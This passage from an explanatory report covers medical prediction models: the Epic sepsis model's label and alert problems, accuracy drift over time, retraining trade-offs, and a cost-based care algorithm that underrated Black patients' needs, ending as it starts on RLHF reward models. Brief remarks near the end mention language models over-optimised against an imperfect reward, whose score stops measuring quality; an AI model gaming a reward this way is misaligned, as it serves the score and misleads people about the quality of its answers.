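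The third possible cause is that Epic had developed the model at only three health systems. Its accuracy did vary between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, describes a study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse at hospitals where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once. Sepsis may be harder to distinguish from other problems in sicker patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined results on about 920,000 patient encounters and found an average AUROC of 0.65. Nearly all the variation between sites was due to real differences rather than chance.

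Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) studied two public emergency departments in Houston in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* and found that half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after onset. They suspected that their mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from those in Epic's data, but did not test whether this lowered the model's accuracy. Developing the model at more sites might have helped with such differences, but it would not have solved the timing problem, because doctors in every hospital order antibiotics when they suspect sepsis.

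### Alerts at the start of the pandemic

In the spring of 2020, the mix of patients in American hospitals changed within weeks. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the model's alerts in four health systems, with at most one alert per patient per day. They compared a week shortly before each system's first COVID-19 case with a week shortly after it:

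| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 days before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |

Between the first and last of these weeks, the number of daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The University of Michigan's hospital paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many.

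The share rose partly because hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so many of the healthier patients were no longer there. If the only change had been that patients without alerts stayed away, the share would have risen to 14% (953 alerts among 6,634 patients). The rest of the increase required about 410 more alerts a day, so the hospitals must also have had more patients with high scores.

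These additional alerts may have been correct. In the first wave of the pandemic, more than a quarter of hospitalised COVID-19 patients needed intensive care or died. Wong and colleagues did not measure the model's accuracy, and Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients with COVID-19 about as well as it ranked other patients, despite a large difference in alerts. The alert counts therefore show a distribution shift, but not that the model got worse at recognising sepsis. Correct alerts can still be unhelpful if they lead to the wrong response. Many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections, and antibiotics do not work against a virus.

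### Version 2 at four health systems

Epic released a second version in November 2022. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic also replaced the billing codes with Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires both a suspected infection and organ dysfunction. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, the company said this definition had not existed when it developed the first model. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic now recommends training the model on a hospital's own data before use. Epic said that by August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used version 2, but more than 100 organisations still used version 1.

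*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated version 2 on 227,091 encounters in the months after four health systems introduced it. All four had first refitted the model to their own past patients. For each site, the researchers looked for the threshold at which the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
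|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC before clinicians acted | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

Version 2 clearly outperformed version 1, which kept running in the background on the same patients. Version 1's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, and its positive predictive value was 7–14% at the same sensitivity. Version 2's AUROC also fell by only 0.01 to 0.03 when Wong and colleagues excluded scores that came after clinicians had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, so it depended much less on those orders than version 1 seems to have done in the earlier Michigan data.

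Most alerts were still false. The model ranked patients most accurately at MetroHealth, but its positive predictive value was lower there than in Oregon, partly because sepsis was less common at MetroHealth. Staff who responded to every alert would have had to check 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours.

The sensitivity of 60% also leaves out some patients. Version 2 is unreliable in the first hour until blood count results arrive, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan and 10–20% elsewhere. Counting them as missed lowers the sensitivity at Michigan from 60% to 42%.

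### Clinicians' decisions in the label

Under the new definition, the label still depends on clinicians' decisions. Wong and colleagues identified sepsis cases automatically by looking for signs of organ dysfunction together with orders for a culture and antibiotics. A patient with sepsis whom nobody treated therefore counted as a non-case. If the model had flagged that patient, its correct warning would have counted as a false alarm.

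An alert can also add a sepsis case to the data. If it leads a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics for a patient with failing organs, that patient may then meet the definition of sepsis, with or without a real infection. This form of performative prediction makes the model look more accurate. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after hospitals switched to version 2, which is evidence against a large effect from the switch. But all four systems already used version 1's alerts, which may have influenced the earlier rates.

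*When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary data leakage, where a model uses information that would not have been available at the time, such as a discharge code. An order for a blood culture is available when the model computes its score, so checks for leakage will not flag it, but doctors most need a warning before the order is placed. Deleting orders from the inputs does not fully solve the problem, because a worried nurse may also measure a patient's blood pressure more often. The paper cites research on about 43 million hospitalisations in which models that used only administrative data and the activity of care teams performed nearly as well as models that used full medical records. Staff behaviour is therefore a strong indicator of how ill a patient is, and it can help to rank patients whom staff are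 already worried about, but it is less useful for finding patients they have overlooked.

### One score per patient or every score

The AUROC also depends on whether researchers evaluate the model per patient or per prediction. In the preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) compared the two on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals near Boston. They used the general form of version 2, without local refitting. Staff did not see the model's scores, so the scores could not influence treatment or labels.

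The per-patient evaluation used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. The AUROC was 0.86. At a threshold of 25, the positive predictive value was 14.5%, or about six false alarms for every true one. The per-prediction evaluation went through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours. The average AUROC was only 0.62, and the positive predictive value was 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one.

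The second method is closer to what a doctor experiences. A doctor who receives an alert does not know when, or whether, sepsis will begin, but the per-patient evaluation uses this information to select the scores. The per-patient evaluation also includes many easy comparisons. Half of the stays without sepsis lasted less than five hours, and most of those patients never had a high score. Once they have gone home, the model has to identify sepsis among people ill enough to stay, which is probably harder. Comparisons between old patients with sepsis and young patients without it also raise the per-patient AUROC, which was 0.86 overall. Among patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases, it was only 0.75.

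Many hospitals silence further alerts for some hours after the first. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this with an eight-hour pause, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53. They suggest that an early false alarm often suppressed the alert that would have come shortly before sepsis began.

### What local refitting and validation changed

It is hard to tell how much of version 2's improvement came from local refitting. Epic changed the algorithm and the label at the same time, and all four health systems in the February 2026 study had refitted the model, so Wong and colleagues could not assess it without refitting. In an indirect comparison, the general version at the Boston hospitals reached a per-patient AUROC of 0.86, within the range of 0.82 to 0.92 for the refitted models. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from the new algorithm and label.

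Refitting may matter more for individual predictions. The four refitted models had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours. According to Tuttle and colleagues, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* also evaluated a locally trained version and found an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours. Both results are well above the 0.62 in Boston, but Tuttle and colleagues averaged over each hour of the stay, so different methods may explain part of the gap.

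Local validation shows a hospital what a given score means for its own patients, though it does not improve the model's ranking of them. Even after refitting, a threshold of 14 at Michigan caught the same share of cases as a threshold of 37 at Emory. Epic suggests starting with a threshold of 25, which would catch fewer than 60% of cases at Michigan but more than 60% at Emory and MetroHealth, with more false alarms.

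## How fast deployed models lose accuracy

Hospitals that kept the first Epic Sepsis Model used the same formula for years while patients and treatments changed. Several research groups have measured how much accuracy models lose as they age, and their results range from almost no loss to a sudden collapse, partly because the groups define loss differently.

### 128 pairs of model and dataset

Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran an early test across several industries. They used 32 datasets on the weather in Basel, waits at hospital clinics, flight delays at American airports and the prices of 11 stocks. On each they trained a linear regression, a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a neural network, which made 128 pairs. For every pair they simulated 20,000 deployments. Each simulation picked a random date $t_0$, trained the model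 on the year before it, and tested the model on data from $dT$ days later. The measure of ageing was the ratio of mean squared errors:

$$E_{\text{rel}}(dT)=\frac{\text{MSE}(t_0+dT)}{\text{MSE}(t_0)} .$$

Vela and colleagues reported degradation in 91% of the pairs, but did not say how much the error had to grow to count. The same relative increase in error can also mean very different losses in accuracy. At the start, the models explained between 70% and 90% of the variance in the outcome. If the error doubles and the variance stays the same, a model that explained 90% still explains 80%, but one that explained 70% explains only 40%.

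Accuracy declined in several ways. In some cases the error grew slowly, at most in proportion to the model's age. In others it stayed low for a year or more and then rose sharply. Some models kept a moderate median error while the gap between their better and worse results widened. Errors could also rise and fall with the seasons. A neural network trained on only three months of weather data had higher seasonal peaks in error than one trained on a full year, presumably because its training data didn't cover the other seasons.

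Some models lost little accuracy over time. On one dataset, a linear regression stayed accurate for years, while a neural network with the same training data began to fail after one. The model determines how much accuracy is lost when the data change, but a fixed model's expected error stays the same if the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes does. Vela and colleagues therefore went too far in concluding that the causes of this loss lie in the models rather than the data. They had excluded datasets with abrupt changes in the outcome, but gradual changes can also reduce accuracy. For example, a steadily rising stock price eventually leaves the range of the training data, and a random forest cannot predict a price above the highest in that data.

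### Comparing an old model with a new one

A model's accuracy can fall because new cases are harder to predict, and retraining will not fix that. To account for this, *Large-Scale Study of Temporal Shift in Health Insurance Claims* (Ji, Alaa and Sontag, 2023) compared models trained on last year's data with models trained on this year's, testing both on this year's patients. The study covered 242 medical outcomes, such as a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes within three months, in the records of 1.6 million Americans from 2015 to 2020.

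Of 1,010 such comparisons, only 9.7% showed a meaningful loss for the whole population. When a program searched for groups of patients on whom the old model did worse, it found one in 93.0% of comparisons. The 93.0% figure is probably too high, because the program could use the outcome to define a group. Suppose the old model gives some patients a 12% risk, the new one gives them 10%, and their true risk is 11%. Neither model is better, but the old one looks worse on every patient who stayed healthy because it gave them a higher risk.

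Losses build up over longer periods. In *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026) used records from 2005 to 2021 to predict suicide attempts within a year among mental health patients at Mass General Brigham, a Boston hospital group. They measured loss as a share of the AUROC above 0.5, the value for random guessing. If a new model has an AUROC of 0.80 and an old one has 0.77 on the same patients, the loss is 0.03 out of 0.30, or 10%.

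| Training method | AUROC in the training year | AUROC of older models on 2020 patients | Loss after eight years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current year only | 0.763 | 0.829 | over 17% |
| All years so far | 0.800 | 0.846 | 12.1% |
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 0.881 | 7.7% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 0.808 | 5.2% |

ADAPT, the researchers' own method, fits a separate model to each year's data. It treats mixtures of these models that still work reasonably well on recent patients as possible futures, and picks the model that does best in the worst of them. This assumes that the future will resemble some blend of the past and present. Maximin allows for a wider range of futures. It lost the least accuracy over eight years, but it was the least accurate to begin with.

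For a model trained on all past years, the loss averaged 5.1% after two years and 12.1% after eight. From an AUROC of 0.80, that would be a drop to about 0.785 after two years and 0.764 after eight. Yet the older models did better on 2020 patients than new models had done, on average, in their own training years. The 2020 patients must have been easier to rank, so a hospital that tracked only the raw AUROC could have missed the loss.

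The loss of accuracy also depends on the task. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness*, trained neural networks on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and tested them on later patients. By 2017–2019 the AUROC for sepsis had dropped by 0.090, which meant about one more missed case for every 11 patients with sepsis. Performance fell less for predictions of death and of the need for a ventilator. Invariance methods brought no consistent improvement over ordinary training.

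### Why ranking can hold while calibration fails

Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models from 2003 admissions to American veterans' hospitals and followed them for nine years. All seven kept ranking patients by risk about as well as before. Their calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies, got worse because they increasingly overestimated the risk. The problem grew over time for the regression models but stayed small for the random forest and the neural network.

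The main cause was a change in how common kidney injury was. Let $\pi$ be the share of patients who develop it. By Bayes' rule, the odds for a patient with inputs $x$ are

$$\frac{\Pr(Y=1\mid x)}{\Pr(Y=0\mid x)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{p(x\mid Y=1)}{p(x\mid Y=0)} .$$

In a pure label shift, only $\pi$ changes. If it falls from 10% to 5%, everyone's odds shrink to 47% of what they were. A patient with a 30% risk under the old model now has a true risk of 17%, and one with a 60% risk under that model has a true risk of 42%. The old model overestimates both risks but still ranks the second patient above the first. The AUROC stays the same because the distribution of scores has not changed among patients with the injury or among those without it.

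A model's AUROC can fall even if every risk it predicts is still correct. For example, if a hospital stops admitting patients who are plainly at low risk, the remaining patients are harder to tell apart, so the AUROC falls.

More recent data show both kinds of loss. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four AI systems in one healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months, during which nobody changed the models or their thresholds. The calibration slope is 1 if the spread of the stated risks is right, and below 1 if they are too extreme. With a slope of 0.71 and no other error, a stated risk of 90% would correspond to an actual risk of 83%, and a stated risk of 1% to an actual risk of 4%.

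| System | AUROC: before use | First six months | Later | Slope: before use | First six months | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| C: diagnosis in clinics | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D: risk from scans | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

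In systems A and B, calibration clearly worsened within six months, while AUROC, which measures ranking ability, barely changed. System D lost the most ranking ability but kept the best calibration, so calibration is not always the better warning of decline. The results are hard for others to check because the systems are anonymous.

Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) found much less loss of accuracy in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*. They tested models for sepsis, delirium and kidney injury at two German hospitals on patients from the years after training, up to 2021. The AUROC did not change significantly between years, and alerts did not surge during the pandemic. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but not enough to change the models' net benefit, which weighs correct alerts against false ones. Several of the researchers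 worked for Dedalus, a health software company. The sepsis and delirium labels came from discharge codes that do not record when an illness began, so an alert could count as correct even if it came after onset. This may make a model look more stable than it would be if used for early warning.

### Gradual and sudden loss

Average error can creep or jump for the same underlying reason. Suppose a share $s$ of cases comes from a new population, and the model's error within each population stays constant. Then

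$$\text{error}=(1-s)\,e_{\text{old}}+s\,e_{\text{new}} .$$

If the error is 5% on familiar patients and 30% on new ones, each ten-point rise in $s$, the share of new patients, adds 2.5 points to the average error. If new patients gradually become 20% of the total over four years, the average error rises from 5% to 10%, or about 1.25 points a year. If they all arrive in one week because a neighbouring hospital closes, the same rise happens within that week. In both cases, the error stays at 5% for familiar patients and is 30% for new ones from the first day.

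Missing data can make a case unlike those a model was trained on, even when the patients themselves are similar. In Kopanitsa's data, worsening calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs, such as blood test results that had not come back, than with changes in patient demographics.

An abrupt change in the records can also have little effect on accuracy. American hospitals replaced their diagnosis codes in October 2015, but accuracy on the suicide data did not drop sharply. ADAPT's AUROC on 2020 patients was 0.863 with training data up to 2015 and 0.869 with data up to 2016. One likely reason is that Xiong and colleagues had grouped related codes from both systems into the same categories, so the model's inputs changed less than the codes did.

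A fixed decision threshold can turn a small shift in scores into a large change in decisions. Suppose a model's scores follow a normal distribution, and staff get an alert when a patient's score is more than two standard deviations above the mean. About 2.3% of patients trigger an alert. If every score rises by half a standard deviation and the threshold stays the same, 6.7% do, nearly three times as many, even though the ranking of patients hasn't changed. This effect may have contributed to the jump in sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020.

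The usefulness of an alert can also fall when neither the model nor the threshold has changed. Take a model with a sensitivity of 60% that correctly leaves 90% of healthy patients alone (its specificity). With a share $\pi$ of patients who have the disease, the positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV}=\frac{0.6\,\pi}{0.6\,\pi+0.1\,(1-\pi)} .$$

Among 10,000 patients at a prevalence of 7%, the model flags 420 of the 700 sick patients and 930 of the 9,300 healthy ones, so 31% of its alerts are correct. At a prevalence of 2%, it flags 120 of 200 sick patients and 980 of 9,800 healthy ones, so only 11% are correct. Staff get 1,100 alerts instead of 1,350, but the number of real cases among them falls from 420 to 120. The model's overall accuracy rises from 87.9% to 89.4%, because it is right more often about healthy patients, and they now make up a larger share of the total.

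Language models that users reach through a provider can also change suddenly, because the provider can replace or adjust them. The review *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-4 answered the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart, and chose a different answer 25.5% of the time. That is weak evidence of decline, since language models can give different answers even on the same day, and a changed answer may be a better one. The review also cites broader tests in which GPT-4 became worse at following instructions. These results concern an old model, and they measure changes to the product rather than the ageing of a fixed model. Optimising a language model too strongly against an imperfect reward can also cause sudden failure.

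### What retraining gains and costs

Retraining lets a model learn new relations between inputs and outcomes, but using only recent data leaves it fewer cases to learn from. Suppose a hospital wants to estimate a risk that is now 10%. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points with the latest year's 400 patients and 0.67 with five years' 2,000 patients. If including the older data shifts the estimate by one point on average, the typical total error is $\sqrt{0.67^2+1^2}=1.2$ points, so the older data still help. A two-point shift raises the error to 2.1 points, and the hospital should then drop the older data.

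Adding older training data can make a model better or worse. In the suicide study, models trained on all past years ranked current patients better than models trained on the current year alone. Suicide attempts are rare, so one year supplies few examples, and most of the patterns in older data still apply. In intensive care, models trained only on 2017–2019 beat models trained on 2008–2016 by up to 0.071, though not for every task. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (2023) proposes testing whether old data hurt because of their age by cutting the full history down to a random sample of the same size as the recent window, so that only the age of the data differs.

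A full refit is often unnecessary. If only the base rate has changed, multiplying everyone's predicted odds by the same number restores calibration, and estimating that number takes far fewer cases than training a model. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* lists this kind of recalibration alongside partial updates, such as adjusting the final values in a random forest's trees. It also warns that a full refit on a small new sample can overfit. Updating a neural network on new cases alone can also make it lose its ability to recognise rare diseases, which Guan and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting.

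New labels may also reflect the model's own influence. If a warning leads doctors to treat a patient in time, the records show a patient with alarming symptoms who came to no harm. A model retrained on such records may learn that the symptoms are harmless. *Advanced cardiovascular risk prediction in the emergency department*, a plan for updating a model used on emergency patients, lists this as one reason to expect the model's accuracy to decline.

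Hospitals also have to wait for outcomes before they can retrain a model. It takes a year to learn whether a patient attempts suicide within a year, so even the newest complete training data are a year old. Xiong and colleagues measured how much accuracy older models had lost by comparing them with a model trained on patients from the same year as the test patients. No hospital could have had that model at the time, so the reported losses overstate how much accuracy yearly retraining could recover.

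How often a model needs retraining depends on how fast its task changes. Guan and colleagues cite a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland in which models that predicted deaths remained useful for more than a year. Davis and colleagues advise against relying only on fixed yearly or twice-yearly updates, because calibration can worsen quickly in some periods and hardly at all in others.

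## A health-care algorithm that predicted cost instead of need

Retraining can keep a model accurate at predicting its label, but it does not help if the label is the wrong thing to predict. One example is an algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much a patient's treatment would cost, and health systems used that prediction as a measure of how much care the patient needed. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) showed that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score.

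### Who qualified for extra care

The algorithm helped select patients for "high-risk care management" programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems want to offer them to the patients who would benefit most, and assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. By industry estimates, such tools scored about 200 million Americans a year.

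Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, 26% more than the 3.8 among white patients. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also showed that Black patients were sicker. The researchers then simulated a selection without this gap by replacing white patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients from below it, until the patients at the margin were equally healthy. This raised the Black share of the automatically identified group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

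A better algorithm would probably not raise the share of Black patients to 46.5%. The simulation used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which are not known in advance. It also never moved sick white patients from below the threshold to above it. When the team trained a model to predict illness, 26.7% of the patients in its top 3% were Black.

### An accurate prediction of the wrong quantity

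The algorithm's inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and past costs, but not race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year, and it did so about equally well for Black and white patients. Among patients with scores in the top 5%, average spending in that following year was $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients, a difference of only 4%.

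But at the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than white patients. They had less surgery and saw fewer specialists, but had more emergency visits and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage cannot explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other barriers, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, mistrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to Black doctors accepted more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to white doctors.

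A simplified model shows how lower spending leads to unequal scores. Let $H$ be a patient's need, measured in chronic conditions, and let $s_g$ be the yearly spending per condition in group $g$. The cost is then $C=s_gH$. If the algorithm predicts cost perfectly, patients with the same score have the same $C$, so

$$\frac{H_{\text{Black}}}{H_{\text{white}}}=\frac{s_{\text{white}}}{s_{\text{Black}}}.$$

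Suppose spending per condition is $2,000 for white patients and $1,600 for Black patients. At a predicted cost of $8,000, a white patient has four conditions and a Black patient has five. Removing race from the inputs does not prevent this difference, because past spending already reflects the gap.

A held-out test on cost cannot reveal the problem because it compares the score with $C$ and never uses $H$. In this example, the test error is zero. More data from the same source would improve an imperfect model's estimate of $C$, but the ratio of needs would still approach 1.25. The problem occurs even without distribution shift, when the hospital's patients match the training data exactly. It also doesn't require the extreme optimisation of a proxy that can cause problems in language models.

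The researchers needed a second measure of the same goal to find the problem. They compared that measure between patients from different groups who had the same score. A similar comparison could test whether billing codes are a good label for sepsis.

### Three labels for the same patients

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way, each with a different label: total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients in the top 3% of each model's scores. The middle columns show these patients' share of all costs and chronic conditions in the test data.

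| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The paper describes the models' predictive performance as similar, but the group chosen by predicted illness had 41% more chronic conditions than the group chosen by predicted cost, and nearly twice the share of Black patients. The choice of label therefore set the objective and affected which patients would get help.

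Even for a programme meant to save money, avoidable cost is a more suitable label than total cost. According to Obermeyer and colleagues, care management does not reduce overall spending. It mainly prevents crises that lead to emergency care, while spending on primary care goes up. The model trained on chronic conditions captured 18.2% of the avoidable cost, almost as much as the 18.7% captured by the model trained on total cost.

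### The developer's reply and a new label

The algorithm was part of Impact Pro, a product of the insurer UnitedHealth Group's subsidiary Optum. In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The company answered that the cost model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do" (Star Tribune, *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*). This was true, but it does not justify using the model to find the patients with the greatest needs.

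Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to a news report reproduced by the AI Incident Database. The company said the cost model was only one of many pieces of information used to select patients, and that the doctor's expertise was the most important.

The hospital's enrolment figures suggest that doctors corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have given 26.9%. The enrolled patients made up 1.3% of the sample and had 3.3% of all chronic conditions. The same number of patients chosen only by predicted health would have had 7.6%. Eligibility rules and other practical limits on enrolment, which the simulations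 left out, may explain part of that gap.

Optum repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but changed the label to an index that combined health and cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758 conditions. However, if the health part of the index was based on chronic conditions, some of this improvement came from training the algorithm on the same measure used to judge it. Laboratory results would have been a more independent test.

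### Problems with the alternatives

Need is also hard to measure. A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnoses, and people who rarely see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of a diabetes model whose label records only whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease. The model underestimates risk for every group, but especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

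The original finding holds despite this weakness. If doctors miss more illness in Black patients, the true difference in illness at the same score is larger than the recorded one. Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests also support the finding, although they exist only for patients who came in for them. The weakness is a problem for the replacement label, though, because a model trained on diagnoses will still rank patients with undiagnosed illness too low.

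Even a perfect measure of need would not show who would benefit most from the programme. A patient with terminal cancer may gain less from an extra nurse than someone with poorly controlled diabetes. Obermeyer and colleagues acknowledge that finding those who benefit most is a causal question, which requires comparing how each patient would do with and without the programme. Medical records contain only one of these outcomes. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that better labels cannot completely solve problems of this kind. A record of how ill a patient became, for example, does not show how ill the same patient would have been under other circumstances.

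Sometimes developers do want to predict cost. *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) suggests that they can then adjust the loss function to correct for health disparities. Where need matters most, it recommends a different label, such as the number of chronic diseases.

A developer may also have no label except cost. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) tested this case on the care-management data and found that leaving out some inputs can make the selection both more accurate and fairer. This can happen because an input may predict cost by indicating who has poor access to care. Suppose that living far from a clinic lowers patients' spending but not their need. A model that uses distance as an input will then give remote patients lower scores than a model that doesn't.

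The *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide by Obermeyer and others, appears to take the opposite view. *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021) quotes the playbook's advice to focus on the target, because a model that predicts a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. Both views can be right if dropping inputs reduces the bias without eliminating it. The playbook also reports that algorithms with the wrong target are far more common than algorithms that have the right target but predict it poorly for underserved groups.

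### Auditing a label

Averages can hide the errors that a bad label causes. Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited the commercial score again in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, using synthetic records that Obermeyer's team had generated from the real ones. They converted the score into a predicted number of chronic conditions and sorted the records into five groups of patients with similar predictors of illness. On average, the score predicted 1.35 conditions per patient and patients had 1.36, so a check on the whole population would have found nothing wrong. But the prediction was 0.78 conditions too low in the sickest group, about a third of the records, and too high in the other four.

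The score underestimated the number of conditions by 0.65 more for Black patients than for white patients. This is partly because 49% of Black patients' records were in the sickest group, compared with 33% of white patients', and the score was too low for both in that group. Since the errors cancel overall, predictions in the other groups must have been too high by about 0.4 on average, which is roughly 1.2 above the error in the sickest group. The 16-percentage-point difference in the share of records in the sickest group therefore explains about $0.16\times1.2\approx0.2$ of the 0.65 gap. Most of the rest comes from differences between Black and white patients in the same group.

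Modenesi and colleagues also trained two models of the same type on the same inputs, one to predict cost and the other to predict chronic conditions. The racial gap was about 0.60 conditions for the cost model and 0.13 for the conditions model. The cost model also overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which an audit by race alone would have missed. As they point out, an audit cannot detect bias in the outcome it uses as the truth. Their audit worked only because the data included a better measure than cost. If diagnoses understate Black patients' illness, the conditions model's true gap may be larger than 0.13.

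*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, published in 2025, proposes a metric for choosing between labels before anyone uses the model. The metric, AEquity, is based on how easily a model can learn each label for each subgroup. On the care-management data, AEquity needed only 1,024 patients, 3% of those available. It could save effort when several labels are available, but it cannot supply a good label if all of them are biased.

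*AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity*, a 2026 framework, recommends a "proxy audit", a check of what the label measures and for whom. For the cost algorithm, this would have meant linking insurance claims to clinical records and testing calibration in each group. The framework also recommends regular reports on who enrols, since trust, language and the difficulty of navigating the health system can make enrolment unequal even if selection is fair.

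In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (2025), Coots, Linn and colleagues examined seven prominent healthcare algorithms and found that popular ways of making them fairer can worsen outcomes for every racial group. They recommend judging an algorithm by its effects on patients.

### What has changed since 2019

Obermeyer and colleagues hoped that Optum would include the improvements in a later version and that other developers would follow. In February 2024, Obermeyer told the US Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use, though he did not name them or say how many there were (Obermeyer, 2024, *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*). He also said that many developers still described predictions of cost as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs".

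Obermeyer proposed that public insurance programmes such as Medicare require developers to state exactly what their algorithms predict. Evaluators would then test the predictions on independent data, both overall and in protected groups, without needing access to the code. He has an interest in such testing because he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that evaluates medical algorithms, though it offers this service for free. The cost algorithm would pass such a test if its stated target were cost, so the test would help only if the developer had to name health needs as the target or the evaluators checked the scores against illness.

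## Language models trained against an imperfect reward

The health-care algorithm's label was wrong before training began. In language models, a score can start as a good measure of quality and become a bad one, because training a model to raise the score changes the answers being scored. Companies train chatbots this way after the models have learned to predict text.

### From human comparisons to a reward

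The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second neural network that gives any answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that the chance of preferring $y$ to $y'$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

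$$\Pr(y\succ y')=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}} .$$

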